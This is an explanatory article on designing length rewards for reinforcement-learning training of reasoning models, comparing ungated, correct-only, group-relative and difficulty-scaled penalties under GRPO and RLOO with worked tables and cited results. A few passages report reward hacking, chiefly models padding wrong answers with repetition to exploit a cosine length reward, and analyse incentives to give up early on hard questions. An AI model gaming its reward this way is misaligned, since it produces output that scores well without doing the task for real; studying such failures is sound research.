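# Length rewards in reasoning training: correct-only, group-relative and difficulty-scaled designs

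## How group-based training works and what a length term does to it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and training then makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. The resulting models often write far more than a question needs. Every token (a word or piece of a word) takes computing time, so many training recipes add a *length term*, a part of the reward that favours answers with fewer tokens.

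Designers disagree about how to build the length term. They can penalize every answer for its length or only the correct ones, compare the lengths of answers to the same question, reduce the penalty on hard questions, or keep the penalty crude and fix the training procedure instead. The designs differ in whether the term ever rewards a short wrong answer and in the length at which answers settle during training. Both depend on how the training procedure turns rewards into updates.

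### Checkable answers and overthinking

The simplest reward, used in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses +1 and −1. Under either rule, a correct answer of 9,000 tokens gets the same reward as a correct answer of 900, so if extra checking raises the chance of success even slightly, training favours it. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) attribute the growth of answers in this kind of training to models producing long chains of reasoning for marginal gains in correctness.

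Most experiments on the subject use the same few sets of mathematics questions. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 high-school competition problems from the larger MATH set. AMC and AIME questions come from the American Mathematics Competitions and the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination. A year's AIME set has only 30 questions, so each question is worth more than three percentage points. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, tested a small open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before any length training. It solved 83.9% of MATH-500 with an average of 5,042 tokens per answer, 71.6% of AMC with 8,202, and 28.9% of AIME with 15,956. It is reasonable for harder questions to get longer answers, but the same model also went through repeated rounds of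 self-reflection when asked "1+1=?".

In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) located the sentence where a model first reached its answer and measured how much text followed. For the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, that text made up 39.8% of the reasoning in correct answers and 42.5% in wrong ones. On MATH-500, the first answer agreed with the final one about 96% of the time, so the later checking rarely changed the answer. These figures support using a length term, but they don't settle which answers it should penalize, because the share of redundant text is similar in correct and wrong answers.

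### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Most length terms run on top of GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well an answer will do. GRPO drops that network and compares answers with each other. For each question the model samples a *group* of answers, 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DAPO*, and a checker or a scoring model gives each one a reward r. The *advantage* of answer i is then

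Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token of the answer receives this one number. A positive advantage makes the answer likelier, a negative one makes it rarer. The *solve rate*, the share of the group's answers that are correct, doubles as a measure of how easy the question is for the model at that moment.

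REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) is the main alternative to GRPO. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models. RLOO subtracts from each reward the mean reward of the *other* answers in the group. For a group of G answers, the result equals G/(G − 1) times (rᵢ − mean(r)), where rᵢ − mean(r) is the numerator of the GRPO formula. RLOO does not divide by GRPO's denominator.

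Take a group of six answers to one question, three of them correct, with no length term in the reward:

| Answer | Tokens | Reward | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,000 | 1 | +1 | +0.6 | +0.50 |
| Correct | 4,000 | 1 | +1 | +0.6 | +0.25 |
| Correct | 6,000 | 1 | +1 | +0.6 | +0.17 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | 0 | −1 | −0.6 | −1.00 |
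| Wrong | 3,000 | 0 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.33 |
| Wrong | 8,000 | 0 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.13 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the GRPO advantages are ±1. (Software that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G gets ±0.91.) If the checker gives +1 and −1 instead, the mean becomes 0 and the standard deviation 1. The RLOO advantages double, but the GRPO advantages are still ±1 because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the two methods as closely related and attributes their practical differences mainly to how each limits the size of an update. That is reasonable when the reward depends only on correctness, but when a length term is added, the division by the standard deviation becomes the important difference.

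Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each question counts. In a group of eight with one correct answer, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the division triples the advantages. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the factor as high as ten for groups of 64 to 128. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this gives too much weight to questions the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. However, they gain weight only relative to training without the division, and evenly split groups still produce the largest updates. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the GRPO update for a question equals the group's standard deviation, which is √(k(G − k))/G when k of G answers are correct. This is zero when the answers are all correct or all wrong, so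 those groups contribute nothing as long as the reward depends only on correctness.

The last column of the table shows a length bias that GRPO has even without a length term. The original loss averages over the tokens in each answer before it averages over answers, so each token in a long answer gets a smaller share of the advantage. Each token in the 1,000-token wrong answer is penalized eight times as strongly as each token in the 8,000-token one. According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, this favours shorter answers when they are correct and longer answers when they are wrong, and it explains part of the growth in length that others had read as a sign of emerging reasoning skill. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length and by the standard deviation. In the paper's experiments, answers kept getting longer under plain GRPO after the reward gains had slowed,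 but not under Dr. GRPO, which also made wrong answers on the test sets much shorter.

Other papers agree on the direction of the effect but less on its size. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model fine-tuned on both correct and wrong answers wrote more than one fine-tuned on correct answers alone. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) agrees that low accuracy pushes answers longer and high accuracy pushes them shorter, but argues that the effect is small under GRPO because the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance within a step. Either way, a designer who adds a length term is adding it to a procedure that may already favor longer or shorter answers.

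### Adding a length term

Liu and colleagues write nearly all the designs in one form: reward = correctness + weight × length score. The simplest version subtracts a fixed price per token,

r = c − w·L

where c is 1 or 0, L is the length in thousands of tokens and w is the weight. This is an *ungated term*, since it applies to correct and wrong answers alike. A *correct-only gate* applies the length term to an answer only if the answer is correct. A *hard cap* is cruder still: an answer beyond a token limit earns nothing, and below the limit there is no length pressure at all.

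Li and colleagues worked out what GRPO does with the general form. If S is the length score, the advantage becomes

A = [(c − mean(c)) + w·(S − mean(S))] / std(c + w·S)

so the length signal enters the numerator at a fixed weight, next to the correctness signal. In a group that mixes correct and wrong answers, and with a small w, the spread in correctness makes up most of the denominator. Doubling w then roughly doubles the influence of length, which is what the designer had in mind.

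### When only length separates the answers

Now suppose every answer in the group is wrong. The correctness part of the numerator is zero for all of them, and the standard deviation in the denominator comes from length alone. With the simple price per token,

A = −w·(L − mean(L)) / (w·std(L) + ε) ≈ −(L − mean(L)) / std(L)

and the weight has gone. Four wrong answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens make the point with two weights a hundredfold apart:

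| Tokens | Reward, w = 0.1 | Reward, w = 0.001 | GRPO advantage, either weight | RLOO advantage, w = 0.1 | RLOO advantage, w = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.1 | −0.001 | +1.34 | +0.200 | +0.0020 |
| 2,000 | −0.2 | −0.002 | +0.45 | +0.067 | +0.0007 |
| 3,000 | −0.3 | −0.003 | −0.45 | −0.067 | −0.0007 |
| 4,000 | −0.4 | −0.004 | −1.34 | −0.200 | −0.0020 |

The shortest wrong answer receives an advantage of +1.34, more than any correct answer received in the six-answer example. Under GRPO, cutting the length weight w by a factor of a hundred leaves this advantage almost unchanged, because w cancels when the rewards are divided by their standard deviation. The ε in the denominator prevents exact cancellation, but at the common setting of one millionth it doesn't matter until w is around a millionth per thousand tokens. Under RLOO, the advantage shrinks in proportion to w.

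All-correct groups behave the same way, and Chang and colleagues derived the result for that case. *Learning When to Think* (2026) encountered this problem with a reward that multiplies correctness by a factor slightly below 1 for every token. Four correct answers might then earn 0.998, 0.996, 0.994 and 0.992, and GRPO turns these small differences into the same +1.34 to −1.34 range. The paper's remedy was to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

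The same cancellation can occur with penalties on things other than tokens. In *When Should a VLM Look?*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved it for a penalty on tool calls by an agent that crops and zooms into images. In an all-correct group whose answers differ only in the number of penalised calls, GRPO's advantages do not depend on the size of the penalty. To preserve that size, they normalise the penalty separately from correctness and only subtract its mean, without dividing by its standard deviation.

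The closest thing to a direct experimental test also comes from agents. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and added a small reward for predicting the next observation. When every attempt in a group failed, the attempts differed mainly in this reward. At weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the advantages reached between 7 and 9 in size, with no trend, and task success ended at 0% or 1%. Advantages that large were possible because the software pooled up to 200 individual steps before normalising. Removing only the division brought success back to the level of training without the extra reward.

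Wang notes that the weight cancels only if the added term supplies most of the variation within the group, and this condition also applies to length terms. In Liu and colleagues' length experiments, for example, an ordinary wrong answer scores −0.5 and a malformed one −1, so a group of failures that includes one malformed answer has unequal rewards, and the weight keeps some influence. The weight can also affect a whole training run even though it cancels in uniform groups. Chang and colleagues trained the same model under GRPO with two weights, one two and a half times the other. The heavier weight shortened answers somewhat more and lowered accuracy by 4.0%, presumably because of its effect in mixed groups.

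But uniform groups are common enough to matter. If a model solves a question 10% of the time, all eight answers in a group will be wrong 43% of the time. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained with a hard cap on answer length and 16 answers per question. Early in training, nearly half of all questions earned zero on every answer, mostly because the answers ran past the cap. Later, the model solved close to 40% of questions on every attempt.

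### Dynamic sampling

One response is to discard the uniform groups. *DAPO* introduced this as *dynamic sampling*, in which the trainer samples more questions than it needs, drops every group whose accuracy is exactly 0 or 1, and continues until the batch is full. *DAPO* dropped these groups because they contribute no update under a pure correctness reward and only dilute the batch, a motive unrelated to length. Dynamic sampling was the last of *DAPO*'s additions and raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50.

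When the reward includes a length term, groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong can still affect training. Dropping them removes exactly the cases in which the length term's weight cancels, which is why Chang and colleagues adopted the filter. Whether the filter drops these groups depends on the quantity it uses. nano-verl's *Recipe* lets the user filter on accuracy or on reward, and NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* describes a filter that keeps groups with a nonzero standard deviation. If the software computes that standard deviation after adding the length term, the filter keeps an all-wrong group whose answers differ in length.

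Dynamic sampling also has drawbacks. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that it discards the hardest and easiest questions, which concentrates training on those of middling difficulty. This is awkward for controlling length because the model could most safely write less on the questions it always solves. The *DLER* runs suggest that the loss is tolerable. With the filter, answers shortened quickly and then grew back to use the 4,000 tokens the cap allowed, while without it they settled at around 2,000. Liu and colleagues attribute that early plateau to the easy questions. But a hard cap gives every answer in an all-correct group the same reward, so those groups can have little direct effect on length, and the plateau probably comes from what is left in the rest of the batch.

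The other response is to remove or change the denominator. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes one setting that turns the division off and another that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, where correctness still varies.

### What "rewarding a short wrong answer" can mean

Critics and defenders of length terms are often talking about different things when they argue over whether these terms reward short wrong answers.

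With an ungated length term, a short wrong answer may outrank a correct one. In the six-answer example, the 1,000-token wrong answer receives −w and the 6,000-token correct answer receives 1 − 6w, so the wrong answer ranks higher once w exceeds 0.2. A designer can prevent this by keeping the largest possible difference in penalties below the reward for being correct. Peng and colleagues prove such a guarantee for their tool-call penalty. At 0.05 per call and at most six calls, the total penalty cannot exceed 0.3, so every correct attempt scores at least 0.7 higher than every wrong one.

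A short wrong answer may instead outrank longer wrong ones, an effect that any ungated length term has, however small its weight. In a mixed group the effect is usually mild. With w = 0.1, the 1,000-token wrong answer in the example scores −0.1 against a group mean of +0.1, so training still makes it rarer. In an all-wrong group, no correct answer raises the mean, and training favors the shortest wrong answer. Withholding the bonus for short wrong answers does not prevent this if longer ones are still penalized. *ERR+* (2026) gives wrong answers no bonus for being shorter than the group's average but penalizes them for being longer. Among four wrong answers of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, only the two longer ones would be penalized, so the two shorter ones would score above the mean and receive positive advantages. Peng and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the length penalty's part of the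 advantage to zero whenever no answer in the group is correct.

Finally, **giving up early may have a higher expected reward than trying**. Rankings within a single group don't reveal this, because it depends on the average over many attempts. Suppose w is 0.02, a tenth of the level at which a wrong answer could overtake a correct one in the example. The length term then subtracts 0.12 from a serious attempt of 6,000 tokens and 0.02 from a hopeless one of 1,000 tokens. If the serious attempt succeeds less than 10% of the time, the hopeless one has the higher expected reward. Peng and colleagues' guarantee does not rule this out either. An attempt with six penalized calls has an expected reward equal to its chance of success minus 0.3, so on a question the agent solves less than 30% of the time, answering wrongly without any calls scores higher on average.

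### Resting length

Suppose a model's answers to some question average 5,000 tokens. If another thousand tokens would raise the solve rate by more than the length term reduces the reward, longer answers get a higher reward on average and training lengthens them. If the gain is smaller than the reduction, training shortens them. The *resting length* is the length at which the gain in accuracy from more tokens balances the pressure to shorten. It differs from question to question, and each design has its own formula for it.

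When every answer in a group is correct, or every answer is wrong, extra tokens bring no gain in accuracy within the group, so a length penalty can only push length down. Under GRPO it does so at full strength regardless of its weight. A correct-only gate removes this pressure from all-wrong groups, because every answer in them earns the same reward of zero, but not from all-correct groups, whose share tends to grow as the model improves. All the upward pressure on length has to come from mixed groups, and it may not be enough. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports runs that ended in *collapse*, in which length and accuracy fall sharply together and do not recover.

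## The case for charging every answer for its length

Running a reasoning model costs money whether its answers are right or wrong, and an ungated length term reflects this in training by penalizing the length of both. If the penalty is a fixed amount per token, the average reward on a question equals the solve rate minus that amount times the average length, which is roughly what an operator paying for compute would want to maximize. A correct-only gate removes the penalty from wrong answers, so a wrong answer of 30,000 tokens receives the same reward as a wrong answer of 300.

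Failures also waste a lot of tokens. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. On MATH-500, the models' wrong answers were longer on average than their correct ones, and many never ended. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, repetition accounted for over 60% of failures. One answer used the word "wait" 577 times and repeated a single paragraph 180 times before it hit the length limit without giving a result. In 87.5% of the cases they checked, the token that ends an answer was among the five most likely next tokens when a loop started over. The models were therefore often close to stopping, and a modest incentive to stop might be enough. Plain GRPO provides little incentive because it spreads the negative advantage of a long failure thinly over its tokens.

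Charging every answer for its length is also simple because it needs no gate, so the length term doesn't depend on the checker's verdict. Under a correct-only gate, a correct answer loses its length term if the checker rejects it for its formatting.

### The linear penalty

Zhang and colleagues used the most direct version,

r = c − α·L/L_max

where c is 1 or 0 for correctness, L is the length of the answer and L_max is the longest answer that training allows. This is the price per token from the previous section with w = α/L_max. Written this way, α is the most that any answer can lose.

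They trained three small models on the MATH training set with a 4,096-token limit, each once with a length penalty (α = 0.1) and once without. With the penalty, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 1,105 tokens per MATH-500 answer instead of 1,929, and its accuracy was 80.4% instead of 77.2%. For two Qwen2.5-Math models, answers were 28% and 40% shorter, and accuracy was 3.2 and 1.2 percentage points higher. This is good evidence that a mild ungated penalty can be harmless. But these models solve about 70% or more of the test questions after training, so groups with no correct answer were probably uncommon, and an ungated penalty does the most damage in those groups.

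The six-answer group from the previous section shows where the damage comes from. With α = 0.1 and a maximum of 8,000 tokens, the linear penalty gives:

| Answer | Tokens | Reward | GRPO advantage | GRPO advantage if only the wrong answers are in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,000 | 0.975 | +1.05 | – |
| Correct | 4,000 | 0.950 | +1.00 | – |
| Correct | 6,000 | 0.925 | +0.95 | – |
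| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.013 | −0.92 | +1.02 |
| Wrong | 3,000 | −0.038 | −0.97 | +0.34 |
| Wrong | 8,000 | −0.100 | −1.10 | −1.36 |

Critics of ungated terms often worry that a short wrong answer will outrank a long correct one. That happens only if

α·(L_correct − L_wrong)/L_max > 1

At usual weights, the objection that a short wrong answer could outscore a long correct one fails. The difference in length can't exceed L_max, so this can't happen while α is 1 or less. In the example, the 1,000-token wrong answer would outscore the 6,000-token correct one only at α above 1.6, sixteen times the weight that Zhang and colleagues used. Their correct answers earned 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for format, which lowers the limit slightly.

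A short wrong answer outranks longer wrong ones, but all three wrong answers have advantages near −1 when the group also contains correct answers. The penalty is too weak here to do much about runaway failures, because it only reduces GRPO's per-token bias against the shortest wrong answer from eightfold to 6.7-fold. If the group consists only of the three wrong answers, the shortest gets an advantage of +1.02 at almost any α.

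The penalty can also reward giving up. At this weight, a hopeless 1,000-token guess has a higher expected reward than a 6,000-token attempt that succeeds less than 6.25% of the time. Zhang and colleagues penalize wrong answers partly for this reason, because they don't want a model to spend tokens on problems it is too small to solve. This is sensible for a finished model but riskier during training, because a question that the model solves 5% of the time may be one it is about to learn.

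GRPO also raises the threshold well above 6.25%. Suppose every group of eight contains four serious attempts of 6,000 tokens and four hopeless guesses of 1,000. Averaged over many such groups, the serious attempts receive a higher advantage than the guesses only if they succeed more than about 27% of the time. Cutting α by a factor of a hundred lowers this threshold only to 25%, because nearly all the pressure to give up comes from groups where every answer is wrong and the weight cancels. Under RLOO, the thresholds are 6.25% and 0.06%. If the trainer drops the all-wrong groups, the serious attempts have a higher average advantage in every remaining group. So whether a mild linear penalty trains a model to give up depends much more on the training procedure than on the weight.

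Zhang and colleagues also tried almost the reverse of a correct-only gate. Wrong answers receive the linear penalty from the first token, while correct answers lose a fixed 0.3 only if they exceed a length threshold that depends on the prompt. A prompt asking for a "long" response removes the penalty on correct answers. After training, both correct and wrong answers were shorter, and the "long" prompt generally gave the best accuracy. Penalizing wrong answers for length therefore did not obviously hurt the models, although the runs trained all the prompt types together and so can't isolate the effect of the "long" one.

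### Penalizing distance from a requested length

A linear penalty always favors fewer tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead put a target in the prompt ("Think for 2,000 tokens", for example) and penalized the distance from it:

r = c − α·|L_target − L|

The length term applies to every answer, correct or not, but it can push answers to be longer as well as shorter. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained for 700 steps with α = 0.0003 per token and target lengths drawn at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens.

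At that weight, missing the target by 3,333 tokens loses as much reward as answering wrongly. Over a 4,096-token window the weight comes to 1.23, about twelve times the value in the linear penalty above. Here a wrong answer can outrank a correct one. If the target is 4,000 tokens, a correct answer of 500 scores −0.05 and a wrong answer of exactly 4,000 scores 0. But the wrong answer that wins is the long one. Giving up early doesn't help either, because a hopeless attempt loses reward for stopping short of the target. In an all-wrong group, GRPO favors the answer closest to the requested length.

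The resulting model followed length instructions well. On mathematics questions, its average length was within about 3% of the target, but misses above and below cancel in that average. The root-mean-square error, which counts both, was 18%. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the average error was 20–40%. Accuracy was about 1% below that of the same model trained without length control, with most of the loss on AIME, where the unconstrained model could write very long answers. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that the design also uses the same number of tokens on easy and hard questions.

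The method has been useful at larger scale. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the Korean company NAVER trained its reasoning model with this reward for about 300 steps, then for about 100 more with a second L1 reward, which multiplies correctness by a length score and so gives wrong answers no reward. NAVER used only five length targets, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, to speed up learning. That was probably wise, because Liu and colleagues found that the second L1 reward was stable with a 4,096-token window but fluctuated with a 16,384-token one. They attribute the fluctuation to targets being spread too thinly over the wider range.

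Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Train Long, Think Short*, tested an even heavier length term. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on GSM8K with a token budget that shrank from 256 to 87. Their triangular length reward rose from zero to its maximum at the budget and fell back to zero at twice the budget, whether the answer was correct or wrong. In one run they gave length a weight of 0.6 and correctness only 0.3. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a wrong answer of exactly 87 tokens, the final budget, scores higher than any correct answer longer than about 130 tokens.

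Accuracy on GSM8K nevertheless reached 85.4% with 92 tokens per answer, compared with 83.6% and 258 tokens for the untrained model. Swapping the weights gave 87.3% at nearly the same length. Letting wrong answers outrank correct ones therefore lowered accuracy by only about two points here, perhaps because GSM8K is easy enough that a model can usually be both correct and on budget.

In a second comparison from the same work, Hammoud and colleagues replaced the triangle with a reward that gives full credit for any length up to the budget, even to a one-line guess. Average length over five test sets fell from 135 tokens to 94, and average accuracy from 57.9% to 55.0%. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 6.6 points. An ungated term seems safer when very short answers get less reward than answers near the target.

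### Penalizing only the longest answers

*DAPO* applies its length penalty only to answers that come close to the token limit. The length term is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then falls linearly to −1 at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops. *DAPO* adds this term to a correctness reward of +1 or −1, whether or not the answer is correct.

The aim was to make training more stable, not to shorten ordinary answers. Treating every cut-off answer as a failure adds noise, because sound reasoning can receive a negative reward merely for running long. Ignoring cut-off answers in the update raised the AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36. Adding the gradual penalty later raised it from 38 to 41.

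All six answers in the example are far below 16,384 tokens, so this length term would not change their rewards. A short wrong answer can never outrank a correct one, because correctness is worth 2 points and the penalty is at most 1. Among wrong answers, length matters only if at least one exceeds 16,384 tokens. An attempt that finishes just before the limit must succeed half the time to beat an immediate wrong guess, but one that finishes by 16,384 tokens loses nothing, so there is little reason to abandon a hard question early.

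For someone mainly worried about endless loops, this is probably the safest ungated term. But it doesn't shorten a 9,000-token answer when 900 tokens would have been enough.

### Withholding the bonus from short wrong answers

*ERR+* offers a compromise in which long wrong answers pay but short ones earn nothing extra. It first measures how far each answer's length lies from the group mean, in standard deviations, and calls this z. The length score is λ = tanh(−0.5·z), which is positive for short answers, negative for long ones and always between −1 and 1. The reward is then

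- 1 + 0.3·λ for a correct answer
- 0.1 + 0.3·min(0, λ) for a wrong answer

Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, treats wrong answers in the same way with a different length score.

In the six-answer group, the correct answers earn 1.12, 1.00 and 0.88, from shortest to longest. The wrong answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens both earn 0.10, and the 8,000-token one earns −0.11. Wrong answers can't outscore correct ones, because a correct answer always earns more than 0.7 and a wrong one never earns more than 0.1.

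The improvement over the linear penalty is clearest when the group contains only the three wrong answers. Under the linear penalty, the 1,000-token answer received +1.02 and the 3,000-token answer +0.34, so the shortest wrong answer was rewarded most. Under the *ERR+* rule both receive +0.71, so being the shortest earns nothing extra, but both values are still positive. The rule also compares each length with the group's own mean, which falls as the answers get shorter, so a length that is safe at one step can count as too long later. The rule therefore slows the shift toward short wrong answers but doesn't limit how short they can get.

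Giving up can also still earn a higher expected reward than a long attempt. With the lengths in the example, a 6,000-token attempt must succeed about 13% of the time to match the expected reward of a short guess, roughly twice the rate required under the linear penalty.

The experiments suggest that the rule reduces accuracy only slightly, at least on fairly easy training questions. *ERR+* first rewards correct answers for drops in the model's uncertainty as it reasons, then applies this length reward in a second phase. Trained on GSM8K with the length phase alone, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 62.9% on five test sets with 5,465 tokens per answer. The untrained model averaged 63.0% with 6,818 tokens, and plain GRPO averaged 64.2% with 7,240. The headline result of 68.4% used both phases and was the best of four runs, which averaged 66.1%. Most of that gain came from the first phase,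 which reached 66.8% by itself.

### Penalizing short wrong answers more

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also applies a length term to every answer. Its reward favors shorter answers when they are correct and longer ones when they are wrong, on the idea that a failing model should perhaps think for longer.

They were trying to stabilize growth in length. With a plain reward for correctness, their models' answers grew until they hit the limit of the context window, and accuracy fell because so many answers were cut off. Their *cosine reward* moves smoothly between a value r₀ at length zero and a value r_max at the maximum length:

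R(L) = r_max + ½·(r₀ − r_max)·(1 + cos(πL/L_max))

Under the usual settings, the reward for a correct answer fell from +2 to +1 as length increased, while the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0. An answer that reached the length limit received −10. With the training limit of 14,336 tokens, the wrong answers in the example would score about −9.9, −9.0 and −4.1, so the longest one receives by far the smallest penalty. A model that answers after 1,000 tokens has to be right 83% of the time for its expected reward to be positive. Yeo and colleagues describe the effect as a kind of trained risk aversion.

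At first the reward worked as intended. Length and training accuracy became steadier, and test results improved. With more training, though, the model lengthened its wrong answers to hard questions by repeating itself, which was easier than working on the problem. The word "alternatively", which the researchers treated as a sign that the model was trying another approach, became less frequent. The pressure to write longer answers was strongest when training accuracy was low, because more of the answers were wrong. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that models exploited rewards meant to encourage longer reasoning.

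Yeo and colleagues fixed much of the problem with a separate penalty of 0.05 on each token in a repeated 40-token sequence. The penalty worked better when applied to the repeated tokens than to the whole answer. Answers became shorter and test results improved again. But the episode still supports the original argument for penalizing wrong answers for their length, because small models already tend to loop when they fail, and a reward that favors long wrong answers encourages looping.

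A milder version of the idea appears harmless but not very helpful. Liu and colleagues reduced the penalty on wrong answers that ran past a target length, hoping to encourage exploration. They tested the change on the 1.5-billion-parameter model at three target lengths. Average accuracy stayed within about one point of the same design without the change, and average length stayed within 100 tokens.

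## The case for charging only correct answers, by a gate or by multiplication

The argument for a correct-only gate is that brevity has value only if the answer is right. A wrong answer of 300 tokens takes less compute than one of 30,000, but it is no more useful. In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025) treat correctness as the definition of success and brevity as a preference among successful answers.

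This matters more during training than afterwards, because the model learns only from answers it samples. Suppose a question takes about 6,000 tokens to solve and an ungated length term shortens the model's failed attempts to 1,000. The model then rarely writes an answer long enough to succeed, so it has few successes to learn from.

*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recommendation model that writes queries, notes that an output can be short because the user's intent was obvious or because the model guessed a popular query without using the input. A penalty on length alone treats both cases the same. With a fixed penalty and no check on quality, the model's reasoning disappeared faster than it could learn to keep its queries relevant.

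### Two ways of writing one reward

Let P(L) be a penalty that becomes more negative with length, and λ its weight. Under a gate,

- r = 1 + λ·P(L) for a correct answer
- r = 0 for a wrong answer

Multiplication instead scales the correctness reward c by a factor that falls as the answer gets longer:

r = c·S(L)

Li and colleagues prove that the gate and multiplication give the same reward when c can only be 0 or 1 and S(L) = 1 + λ·P(L). Multiplication gives a wrong answer 0·S(L) = 0 and a correct answer 1·S(L) = 1 + λ·P(L), which are the same rewards the gate gives. GRPO or RLOO therefore computes the same advantages either way.

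At least one reward appears in the literature in both forms. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) writes Arora and Zanette's design as a product, in which a correct answer earns 1 − α·f(L) and f rises from 0 to 1 with length. Liu and colleagues list the same design as a correctness score plus a penalty that applies only to correct answers.

For questions with right-or-wrong answers, a gate and a multiplier are two ways of writing the same reward, so the choice that matters is whether to apply the length term only to correct answers. Both forms need S(L) to stay above zero, because otherwise a long correct answer could earn less than a wrong one.

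### What changes when wrong answers stop paying

In the same six-answer group, with the linear penalty at α = 0.1 and a maximum of 8,000 tokens, a gate leaves the correct answers with almost exactly the GRPO advantages they had, but gives all three wrong answers −1.00. If the group contains only the wrong answers, every advantage is zero, so training no longer favors the shortest one.

A gate also removes the reward for giving up on a hard question. A hopeless guess gets no reward however short it is, so a serious attempt with any chance of success, even 1%, has a higher expected reward. Under GRPO with the linear penalty, a serious attempt needed a 27% chance of success.

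Even when only correct answers are penalized for length, a short guess can earn a higher expected reward than a longer attempt that is slightly more accurate. On a question with four options, a random guess of 1,000 tokens is right 25% of the time, and a 6,000-token attempt must be right about 26.7% of the time to match its expected reward. This advantage is small, and it shrinks as the weight on the length penalty decreases.

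When only correct answers are penalized for length, the average penalty on a question depends on how often the model solves it. A question the model solves 10% of the time gets a tenth of the average penalty of one it always solves, if the answers are the same length. The pressure to shorten answers therefore falls mostly on easy questions, even though the reward contains no rule about difficulty.

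The drawback of penalizing length only in correct answers is that the reward no longer discourages long wrong ones, so it doesn't offset the original GRPO loss's bias toward them. The endless loops that Zhang and colleagues found in small models would need another remedy, such as a token limit.

Nor does a gate protect every correct answer. Li and colleagues show that when almost all the answers in a group are correct, the group's mean reward is close to the average reward of the correct answers, so the longest of them can fall below it. Their own method, GR³ (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), uses the factor

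S(L) = 1 / (1 + α·L/L̄)

where L̄ is the group's mean length. At α = 0.33, if 15 of 16 answers are correct, a correct answer more than about a quarter longer than average gets a negative advantage. In all-correct groups the problem arises at any weight, so GR³ drops groups in which every answer has the maximum reward. For the rest, Li and colleagues choose the largest α at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost always keeps a non-negative advantage.

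### Delaying the penalty until the model is reliable

Yuan and colleagues' method, Short-RL, adds two conditions to the gate. They developed it after trying Kimi k1.5's length term, which penalizes long wrong answers, on logic puzzles. When they applied that term from the start of training, answers quickly became very short and accuracy became unstable.

Short-RL finds the shortest and longest correct answers in each group, L_min and L_max. Its length term is

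- 0 for every wrong answer
- 0.5 for a correct answer within a tolerance of L_min (200 tokens in the logic experiments)
- 0.5 − (L − L_min)/(L_max − L_min) for a longer correct answer

The whole term switches off whenever accuracy on the current batch falls more than a set margin below that of the best batch so far. The margin was 5 percentage points in the logic experiments.

The tolerance prevents small differences in length from having large effects. The formula stretches any range of lengths to the same scale, so without the tolerance, correct answers of 500 and 510 tokens would receive +0.5 and −0.5 if they were the shortest and longest in their group. With the tolerance, both receive +0.5.

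Yuan and colleagues compared Short-RL with ordinary training and with Arora and Zanette's correct-only reward in one logic setting and three mathematics settings. Each cell gives average accuracy and average tokens per answer at the end of training:

| Setting | No length term | Arora and Zanette | Short-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-RL | 79%, 2,632 | 68%, 843 | 93%, 535 |
| DeepScaleR | 47.2%, 3,072 | 35.5%, 1,537 | 48.0%, 1,700 |
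| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 43.0%, 840 | 37.8%, 655 | 42.9%, 670 |
| SimpleRL-Reason | 42.2%, 791 | 32.2%, 532 | 43.9%, 620 |

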